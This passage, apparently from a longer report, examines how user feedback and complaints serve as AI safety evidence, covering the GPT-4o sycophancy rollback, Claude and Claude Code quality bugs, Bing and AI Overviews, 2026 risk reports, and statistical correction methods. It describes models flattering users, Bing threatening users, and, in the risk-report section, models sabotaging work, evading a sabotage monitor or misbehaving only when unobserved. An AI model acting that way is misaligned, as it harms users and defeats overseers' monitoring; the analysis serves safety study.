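| Tests on fixed sets of questions, such as maths, coding and chat | Generally good | Hardly, because no test required for launch measured it |
| Safety tests | Good | Hardly, because they dealt mostly with malicious users |
| A/B tests of ratings, preferences and usage | Users liked the update | Not if users enjoy flattery |
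| Expert testers' impressions | Some found it slightly off | Yes |

OpenAI launched HH because of positive signals from users, and has since said this was the wrong call. The A/B results deserved little weight in judging whether HH was flattering users, because a flattering model and a better model would both have done well. OpenAI had also trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks, then used the same signal to help judge it.

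Some invented figures illustrate how much the testers' unease should have counted. Suppose one update in ten is sycophantic, and sycophantic updates win A/B tests as often as others do. The chance that a winning update is sycophantic is then still 10%. If testers say that 60% of sycophantic updates feel off, but only 15% of the others, an update that feels off to them has a 31% chance of being sycophantic. A few testers can therefore provide more evidence than a large trial if their reactions depend on the fault and the trial's results don't.

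Accounts differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review.

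OpenAI had other reasons to look for sycophancy. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but that work was not yet part of the company's pre-launch checks.

### Complaints and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April, it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

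User data helped cause the fault that user complaints later helped expose. The A/B test may still have measured users' preferences correctly. It averaged the reactions of everyone in the trial, while the Times describes the people who complained as OpenAI's most vocal users, so the average user may have continued to like HH. People in the trial also saw mostly their own conversations, and someone whose business plan gets high praise may think the plan deserves it. Users can recognise flattery more easily after they see soggy cereal get the same praise.

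An earlier warning came in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. These people said it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his senior staff to look into this. The warning was easy to misread because the writers were delighted, so a program that sorted messages into praise and complaints would have counted their emails as praise.

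The rollback did not remove the problem those emails pointed to. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman said were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than the versions before it. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though it doesn't say how many of them were using GG.

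### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, OpenAI published a longer explanation with further promises about how it would approve launches. The table compares the main promises with what OpenAI has done since.

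| Promise | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, its August 2025 safety document for that model, reports such a test |
| Let problems of behaviour block a launch, even if A/B tests look good | Hard to check, because system cards normally describe models that OpenAI did launch |
| Let users choose between personalities | Available by autumn 2025 |
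| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | OpenAI has published no measure that would show this |

The GPT-5 system card gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. OpenAI also graded a random sample of answers from an early A/B test and found that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Grading answers improves on the April 2025 method, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, because a grader can recognise flattery that the user enjoyed. But OpenAI also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training. As with the thumbs ratings, a model trained to score well on a measure may improve more on that measure than in its actual behaviour.

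Measuring long-term satisfaction may not fix the problem either. Users preferred HH's answers and were also more likely to return to it daily, and some of the people whom ChatGPT harmed most used it for hours every day.

OpenAI soon faced the same conflict again. Experts thought GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, but some users found it cold. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A company can reasonably want both safety and growth, but flattery would help staff meet this target.

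### Anthropic's bugs of August and September 2025

In two later cases at Anthropic, users complained that Claude had got worse, the company's tests did not at first show a problem, and the users turned out to be right.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three separate bugs that affected Claude in August and early September 2025. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the routing bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August.

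According to Anthropic's incident log, the earliest bug began on 5 August, but the company did not open an incident until early September. The bugs had different symptoms and affected different models on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to any single cause.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to a company statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025). An ordinary test can also be too small to detect a rare fault. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, and a bug affects 1% of requests and spoils half of the answers that would have been right. The score falls by 0.4 percentage points, but the score on a 1,000-question test can easily vary by more than a point by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, testers would need nearly 160,000 questions for each version,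 if each version was tested on different questions. Yet at the same rates, a product with a million requests a day would give 4,000 spoiled answers daily.

Anthropic's engineers often could not see the fault those users saw, because the company's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. A user report could therefore give an engineer permission to read the conversation that went wrong, as well as adding to the number of complaints. Anthropic said "detailed community reports" helped it isolate the bugs. It promised more sensitive tests, and better tools for investigating reports without weakening users' privacy.

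### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The complaints about Claude Code had three causes, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* sets out.

| Date of change | What Anthropic changed | What its checks showed beforehand | End of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Cut the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | Slightly less capable, but much faster on most tasks | 7 April |
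| 26 March | Cleared old reasoning after an hour's break, but a bug made this happen on every later turn | No fault found | 10 April |
| 16 April | Told the model to write at most 25 words between steps | No drop in several weeks of testing | 20 April |

Anthropic reduced Claude Code's reasoning because some users had complained that it thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. After the change, users began to complain that the assistant felt less intelligent. Tests had detected a small loss of ability, but Anthropic wrongly expected users to accept it in return for speed.

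Most users left the setting at medium even after Anthropic made it easier to find and change, an implicit signal that could have supported that mistake. People often leave a default alone because they haven't noticed it or don't know what it does, so this behaviour alone didn't show that they were content. Anthropic restored the higher setting after more customers said they would rather choose lower effort for simple tasks themselves.

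Anthropic failed to catch the bug in clearing old reasoning through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, or employees' own use of the product. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 the faulty code and the other code needed to understand it, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

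Anthropic had checked the word limit with too narrow a set of tests. After users complained, staff investigated by removing the model's standing instructions line by line and running a broader set. One test showed that the word limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it.

Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. The detail in users' reports mattered more than the number of angry users. Anthropic says it was eventually able to make the repairs because of people who submitted reports through the product's feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce.

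Many customers thought Anthropic had been slow to believe them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic later said it had made some of the changes for users' benefit. That was true of the cut in reasoning but didn't explain the forgetfulness.

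Outside measurements did not establish how large the decline was. Dave Kennedy, the head of a security firm, said his team had measured a 47% fall in code quality. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its test tasks, almost the same as the 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The two firms measured different things. If Veracode tested the models directly and not through Claude Code, it would have missed these faults, because Anthropic says the direct service was unaffected.

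After the investigation, Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers have, to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to gradually release any change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

### Faults of quality and faults of safety

Both of Anthropic's cases concerned quality more than safety. Careless code can contain security holes, and Kennedy warned that beginners would not catch them. But people complained because the assistant forgot what it was doing and repeated itself, which a programmer notices within minutes. The cases are good evidence that users can detect a visible decline before a company's tests do, but not that they would detect a model that inserted a subtle security flaw into otherwise working code.

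The GPT-4o update was closer to a safety fault. OpenAI said that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this could raise mental health concerns. Yet the public complaints were mostly about embarrassing or absurd praise. The user with the soggy cereal, for example, was in no danger. A user the model had persuaded to stop taking a medicine would have been much less likely to post about it.

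### Bing and AI Overviews

Developers have also used favourable averages to defend a product after something went wrong. In February 2023, about a week after Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to testers, it reported that 71% of ratings on the AI-powered answers were thumbs-up. Around the same time, Bing made threatening comments to some users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft acknowledged that chats of 15 or more questions could go wrong, and soon limited chats to five turns.

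The approval figure may well have been accurate, but it could not have revealed this fault. If 1% of rated answers came from alarming conversations and users gave all of them a thumbs-down, a 71% approval rate would fall by less than one percentage point.

Google made a similar defence in May 2024, after its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, included advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote on the company's blog that people were more satisfied with searches that had the summaries, and that Google had found content that broke its policies on fewer than one in seven million of the different queries that produced a summary. She also said many of the screenshots in circulation were fake.

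But some were real, and Google made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on the use of satire and forum posts in its summaries. Neither of Reid's figures measured how often the summaries were wrong, since a false answer can satisfy a searcher and comply with content policies. Google had tested typical queries before launch, but Reid conceded that millions of people will search for things that testers don't think of.

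### User feedback in the safety arguments of 2026

None of these companies was making a formal safety argument when it cited its users. Anthropic began publishing such arguments regularly in 2026, and it does use evidence from users in them, mostly what users have not reported.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work of an organisation that relied on it. It claims that models trained by Anthropic's current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, consistent goals of their own. Part of the evidence is that customers and staff had used earlier models so widely, sometimes for important work, that Anthropic would expect to have seen warning signs if a model had been pursuing such goals. Anthropic had seen none, and Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor.

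An appendix lists possible sources of warning signs, including Anthropic's own monitoring, outside researchers' work, and informal user reports through thumbs-down clicks, emails and social media. For uses it does not monitor, Anthropic still expects to hear about "a significant fraction" of highly consequential incidents from the people affected. This is an assumption about the reporting probability, r, for which the report gives no figure.

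Anthropic says it put only "modest effort" into checking how reliably people report bad behaviour by a model, and it isn't confident that it would hear of every important kind of problem, even from its own staff. For outside users, it has no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond ordinary reporting channels, which depend on someone choosing to use them.

By contrast, Anthropic did measure how well its automatic monitor works. The monitor is a Claude model that reads at least a tenth of the code edits and commands produced for most employees. In early trials, it caught 91% of 187 simulated acts of sabotage and nearly all of those in smaller sets. There is no comparable figure for human reports. The monitor may catch a smaller share of real sabotage, though, and Anthropic has not tested the whole process from alert to response.

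As with complaints, the strength of users' silence as evidence depends on how likely a model with dangerous goals would have been to produce a sign that Anthropic recognised. That chance could be high for a clumsy model that misbehaved often, but it would be close to zero for one that acted only when nobody would notice. In the second case, users' silence would be almost no evidence of safety. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility but thinks a model is very unlikely to become so careful without earlier models failing in more obvious ways.

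Anthropic therefore relies heavily on other evidence, including simulated scenarios, attempts to examine the model's internal workings and tests of whether the model could hide its goals. Anthropic also says that its argument from experience can't show in advance that all future models will be safe, because the argument applies only to a model similar to an earlier one that people have already used widely.

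The argument is still in use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, includes experience with earlier models among its evidence. The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses such experience as one of four supports for the claim that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. In that report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from customers' use less likely than harm from use inside the company, but is less confident that safeguards would prevent it.

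In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the August report that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, an absence of warning signs is weaker evidence than Anthropic suggests. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

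OpenAI's 2026 documents give user feedback a smaller role. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. No customer has used the model at that stage, so the only user feedback that can count as evidence is feedback on earlier models, which OpenAI has listed as one of the grounds for trust.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers a model's progress from research to staff use to public release. OpenAI isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. None of these safeguards depends on user reports. Public feedback can contribute only after release, mostly by alerting the company to an incident.

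This order of priorities makes sense for sabotage or escape, where waiting for complaints could be disastrous. But as a result, the published arguments give the least coverage to the harms for which users have provided the most evidence. Anthropic's risk reports cover catastrophic risks, while other parts of its safety work address the encouragement of delusions and self-harm. OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of such distress, but that estimate doesn't establish that the product is safe enough for them.

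### Users and tests compared

The table below can't show how often users are right in general, because a company is more likely to publish a long explanation when complaints prove correct than when its engineers investigate and find nothing. When GPT-4 users complained of a decline in 2023, OpenAI only issued a denial.

| Case | What users signalled | What tests showed | Which was right |
|---|---|---|---|
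| New Bing, February 2023 | 71% approval in ratings, but alarming transcripts from long chats | Testing before release had not prepared Microsoft for such chats | The transcripts, about the fault |
| AI Overviews, May 2024 | Higher satisfaction overall, but screenshots of absurd advice | Good enough on typical queries for Google to launch | The genuine screenshots, about the fault |
| ChatGPT, March 2025 | Emails praising extraordinary conversations | No launch test for sycophancy | The emails were a warning, though their writers meant them as praise |
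| GPT-4o, before the April 2025 launch | Preference for the new version and more frequent return | Good scores, but some expert testers uneasy | The uneasy testers |
| GPT-4o, after the launch | Complaints about flattery | Still no launch test for sycophancy | The users who complained |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Worse answers | No matching decline | The users |
| Claude Code, reasoning cut in March 2026 | Too slow before the change, less intelligent after it | A small loss of ability and a large gain in speed | Both, but Anthropic misjudged which users valued more |
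| Claude Code, lost reasoning in March–April 2026 | Forgetful and repetitive | No fault found at first | The users |
| Claude Code, word limit in April 2026 | Worse performance | No drop at first, then 3% on a broader test | The users and the broader test |

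## How can feedback be made into usable safety evidence?

Developers can correct part of the bias in ratings after collecting them. Users rate some subjects far more often than others, so a plain average mostly reflects those subjects. Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, correct for this much as pollsters give less weight to pensioners' answers when too many pensioners respond.

### Reweighting ratings by topic

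Their software first groups conversations by topic. The analyst then estimates quality within each topic and weights it by the topic's share of all conversations, not its share of ratings:

overall quality = sum over topics of (share of all conversations × quality within the topic)

Here is an invented assistant with two topics.

| | Programming | Relationships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
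| Thumbs-up | 72 | 100 | 172 |
| Thumbs-down | 8 | 100 | 108 |
| Approval | 90% | 50% | 61% |

Relationships make up 20% of the conversations but 71% of the ratings, which lowers the average to 61%. Weighting the ratings by each group's share of conversations gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.

That figure is right only if satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to rate. Each row below would produce the same 100 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down for relationships. The last column assumes that the 90% for programming is correct.

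| Relationship users who were satisfied | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 6.7% | 77% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 82% |
| 80% | 6.25% | 25% | 88% |

The analyst has two counts and three unknowns, so the ratings can't show which row is true. More ratings wouldn't help, but outside knowledge of users' habits would. If dissatisfied users are k times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, then

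quality within a topic = thumbs-up / (thumbs-up + thumbs-down / k)

With k = 4, the relationships figure is 100 / (100 + 25), or 80%, and only the bottom row fits.

### How well the correction worked

Morandi and Viswanathan tested the method on a public set of 20,000 answers that GPT-4 had scored, of which about 62% counted as good. They hid the scores, simulated users who rated some of the answers, and tried to recover the 62% from those ratings. Dissatisfied users rated more often than satisfied ones, by a factor that varied between topics up to a set maximum. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

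| Maximum k | Raw average | Reweighting by topic only | Reweighting with prior knowledge of rating habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the raw average's error as 25 to 43 points, but the lower figure in its results is 2.5. With prior knowledge, the error stayed between 4 and 13 points. Four versions without prior knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points when the maximum k was 10. When k was 1, prior knowledge made the estimate worse because the analysts had assumed a bias that wasn't there.

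Even the successful version was imprecise. At a maximum k of 10, its 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%. Such intervals contained the true value in all 50 repeats of the test, but one this wide would hardly help a developer decide whether an update had improved the assistant.

The prior knowledge was also unusually good. Morandi and Viswanathan assumed that satisfied users rate about 7% of answers, which was the average they had built into the simulation. For real products, they suggest estimating k by dividing the thumbs-down on a dashboard by the thumbs-up. This assumes that about half of all answers are good, so putting that k into the formula above always gives a quality of 50%. Their full model is less rigid because it treats k as uncertain and lets it vary between topics, but its estimate of quality still depends on a guess about quality. Having people judge a sample of unrated answers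 would be safer. When Meta did this for BlenderBot, the results implied a k of about four.

The most important limit for safety is that every simulated rating correctly reflected whether the answer was good or bad. The method therefore estimates how many users would approve if everyone rated, not how many got a safe answer. If 200 of the satisfied relationship users had received flattering advice that they would later regret, the corrected figure would count all 200 as successes.

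The software also discarded 49% of the answers because they didn't fit any topic. That may be acceptable for measuring average quality, but a safety analyst might especially want to read the conversations that resemble no others. The method also doesn't account for organised or fake ratings.

### Estimating the reporting rate from repeated reports

With complaints, the missing number is usually r, the chance that a harm leads to a report. Repeated reports of the same event can help to estimate it. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, did this with 223,416 requests that New Yorkers made about street trees. The first report of a fallen branch shows that the branch is there. Any further reports before an inspector arrives show how often people report a branch that is certainly there:

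reporting rate = further reports / total days between first report and inspection

Suppose that 100 branches wait an average of two days for an inspector, and people send 40 further reports in that time. The rate is 40 / 200, or 0.2 reports a day, so a new branch would wait five days on average for its first report. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance that anyone reports a branch within T days is

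r = 1 − exp(−0.2 × T)

This is 63% for a branch that stays for five days and 18% for one that somebody clears away after a day.

Liu and colleagues estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition waited 2.2 days for a first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For problems with roots, sewers or pavements, the waits were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Areas with higher incomes and more graduates tended to report faster. An official who only counted reports could have mistaken slow reporting in Queens for healthier trees. As a check, Liu and colleagues used storm damage, because they knew roughly when it had occurred.

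They suggest that the method could also work for software bugs, which many people can encounter and report separately. An AI developer could use it to estimate how long a bug in a new release goes unreported. But it doesn't easily handle private incidents, such as bedbugs in a flat. Most harmful chatbot conversations are also private, and if only the user and perhaps a partner know about one, there will seldom be independent repeat reports to count. The method also can't detect a kind of harm that nobody reports, because it needs a first report.

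### Estimating it from two overlapping lists

Capture–recapture, a method that ecologists developed to count animals, compares two lists of the same kind of event. *No one data source captures all*, a study of maternal deaths in Indonesia, gives the usual formula:

total = cases on list 1 × cases on list 2 / cases on both lists

Suppose users report 40 harmful conversations in a month, and an audit of that month's conversations finds 200, eight of which users had reported. Users therefore reported 4% of the harmful conversations the audit found. If they reported the same share of all harmful conversations that month, there were 40 / 0.04 = 1,000 in total.

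Taiwan's health authorities used this method after vaccinating pregnant women against swine flu. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Adverse Events Following Pandemic A (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Pregnant Women*, had 16 reports of miscarriage and found 135 miscarriages in a database that linked vaccinations to medical records. Six were on both lists. A version of the formula adjusted for small numbers gave an estimated total of 329:

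(16 + 1) × (135 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 ≈ 329

The reporting system had therefore received about 5% of the cases. With only six matches, the 95% interval for the total was wide, from 196 to 553.

The estimated 329 miscarriages among 14,474 vaccinated pregnant women amount to 2.3 per 100 pregnancies, compared with a normal rate in Taiwan of 12.8. The comparison probably understates the vaccine's risk, because most miscarriages happen early and many of the women were already past that stage when vaccinated. Doctors may also have avoided vaccinating women whose pregnancies seemed at risk. Still, neither the 16 reports nor the estimated total could have shown whether the vaccine was dangerous without the number of women vaccinated and a normal rate for comparison.

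The formula requires that being on one list doesn't affect a case's chance of being on the other. If the auditors in the invented example had searched for angry messages, they would have found many of the same conversations users complained about. With 20 matches instead of eight, the estimated total would fall from 1,000 to 400, though the number of harmful conversations hadn't changed. Lists that cover different people cause the opposite error. If relatives report delusions and programmers report insecure code, few cases will match and the total will be too high. Analysts also have to recognise when two records describe the same case. The total leaves out harms that neither list could include.

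Public lists of AI incidents are poor candidates for this method. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor probably draw on many of the same news stories, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) reports a more extreme version of this problem in aviation. The researchers had planned to compare their collection of accidents with two global lists, but dropped the plan because they had already copied both lists into the collection.

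With three lists, analysts can allow for some dependence between them, as researchers did for bacterial infections in *Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in Tuscany Region, Italy, 2016–2017*. It is simpler for an AI developer to make one of the lists a random audit. Random selection can't depend on whether the user complained, so the share of harmful conversations in the audit that users had reported directly estimates r for the harms that auditors can recognise.

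### Asking randomly chosen users

A developer can also pick accounts at random and ask their owners specific questions, as Instagram did in its survey of bad experiences. This reaches people who would never have looked for a report button.

Surveying a random sample of users works better for common harms than for rare ones. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about seven people in a sample of 10,000. If 1% of the others ticked the wrong box, their roughly 100 false answers would far outnumber the true ones. Some of the seven would also fail to recognise their condition or ignore the survey.

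Privacy is another problem. Answers about suicidal thoughts are sensitive, especially when the developer links them to conversations. Asking for permission helps, but it reintroduces self-selection. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 1,131 users of the companion app Character.AI completed a survey, but only 237 of them also shared their chat histories. The researchers used a statistical correction for this, which depends on assumptions about why the others refused.

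### Asking again later

A rating given on the spot can't reflect what happens afterwards. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, showed that this matters in a study of 200 people who used a chatbot to shop for imaginary products. Half used a model trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on ratings that simulated users gave after learning how the purchase turned out. Everyone rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs.

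| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have thought the models equally good. But the "later" rating came within the same session, and the researchers told buyers whether they had made a mistake. Someone who left a partner on a chatbot's advice may not know even a year later whether that was a mistake.

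Waiting for real outcomes costs money. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. They paid participants $20 an hour plus a $4 bonus, or about $56 each and $55,000 for everyone who finished. People who missed a day despite three reminders were removed from the study.

Repeated surveys also need a comparison group. Akbulut and colleagues found that people's feelings of closeness to the chatbot, and their opinion of its competence, changed mainly because they kept using it and less because it was personalised. Without a group using an ordinary chatbot, the researchers could easily have attributed these changes to personalisation.

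The comparison group can be people who stop using AI. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers offered ChatGPT users $40 a week to give up AI assistants, surveyed them before, during and at the end, and invited them to answer again two weeks later. An experiment like this can show what AI use does to people, which a survey of users alone can't. But this one could include only people willing to stop for $40 a week, so it may have missed those who depended on AI most.

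The longer researchers wait to follow up, the more people drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and tried to reach them again about a year later, but only 439 (37%) answered. Suppose 44 of them had reported a serious harm. The rate among those who answered would be 10%, but the rate for the original group could be anywhere from 4% (if none of the missing were harmed) to 67% (if all of them were). The true rate is unlikely to be near either end, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends similar bounds for incident databases, where the range widens as the unreported share grows.

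### Auditing randomly chosen conversations

An audit can find problems that the user didn't notice. Sharma and colleagues found that 0.076% of a random sample of Claude conversations had a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. At that rate, human auditors would have to read about 1,300 conversations to find one case. If each conversation took five minutes and auditors earned $20 an hour, finding one case would cost about $2,200, and using psychiatrists would cost far more.

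Sharma and colleagues used AI models instead. A cheaper model first set aside conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest. In tests against human labels, the cheaper model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and more than 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one level of the human grade.

The second figure is less impressive than it seems, because a moderate case graded as severe is off by only one level. Moderate cases were about five times as common as severe ones. If the model had graded one in ten moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up about half of the 0.076%.

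Developers can correct for known errors. If a classifier flags a share m of all conversations, catches a share s of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

true prevalence = (m − f) / (s − f)

Suppose that 0.16% of all conversations are flagged as harmful (m), along with 86% of the harmful ones (s) and 0.10% of the harmless ones (f). The true prevalence is then about 0.07%. If f is actually 0.12%, the true prevalence is about 0.05%. When a harm is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate therefore changes the estimate considerably. Measuring f to within about 10% of its value would require people to check several hundred thousand harmless conversations.

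To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues had software summarise groups of similar conversations, and nobody read a user's messages without permission. This limited them to analysing one conversation at a time, so they couldn't follow a user whose delusion grew over several chats or find out what someone did after a chat ended. Their count of users who had acted on a distorted belief is therefore probably too low.

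Reading users' next messages takes fewer resources, and Nam and colleagues avoided self-selection by choosing the programmers they studied at random. But these messages show only whether users liked an answer.

### What each kind of feedback can support

How much feedback a developer needs depends on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This deserves an inquiry | One credible report |
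| It is false that this never happens | One report that investigators have confirmed |
| This has become more common | Dates of the events, the amount of use in each period, and good reason to think r stayed the same |
| This happens in a given share of conversations | The number of conversations, r, and the number of false reports; or a random audit with known error rates |
| This is rare, because nobody has reported it | The amount of use and a minimum value for r, for the rule of three |
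| The product causes this | A comparison with similar people who didn't use it, or a fault that investigators can reproduce |

Under the first two rules, one report can be enough to disprove a safety claim. If a hospital says that its AI scribe never invents a prescription, a single note that contradicts the recording proves the hospital wrong, even if the doctor who sent it has a grudge against the supplier. Such errors could still be rare, but the hospital would need other evidence to show that.

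A claim about frequency still needs a denominator, no matter how many reports there are. *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event reporting with aspirin, statins, and their co-exposure* points out that the FDA's database of suspected drug reactions has no denominator. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that none of its counts estimates how common a failure is.

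*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes dividing incident counts by estimates of use, correcting for late reports, and using Google search data to adjust for publicity. Even with rough estimates of use, this could show that incidents are growing faster than use. It wouldn't give the true rate of harm, because the share of harms that get reported would still be unknown. Search data are also little help when a real increase in harm caused the publicity.
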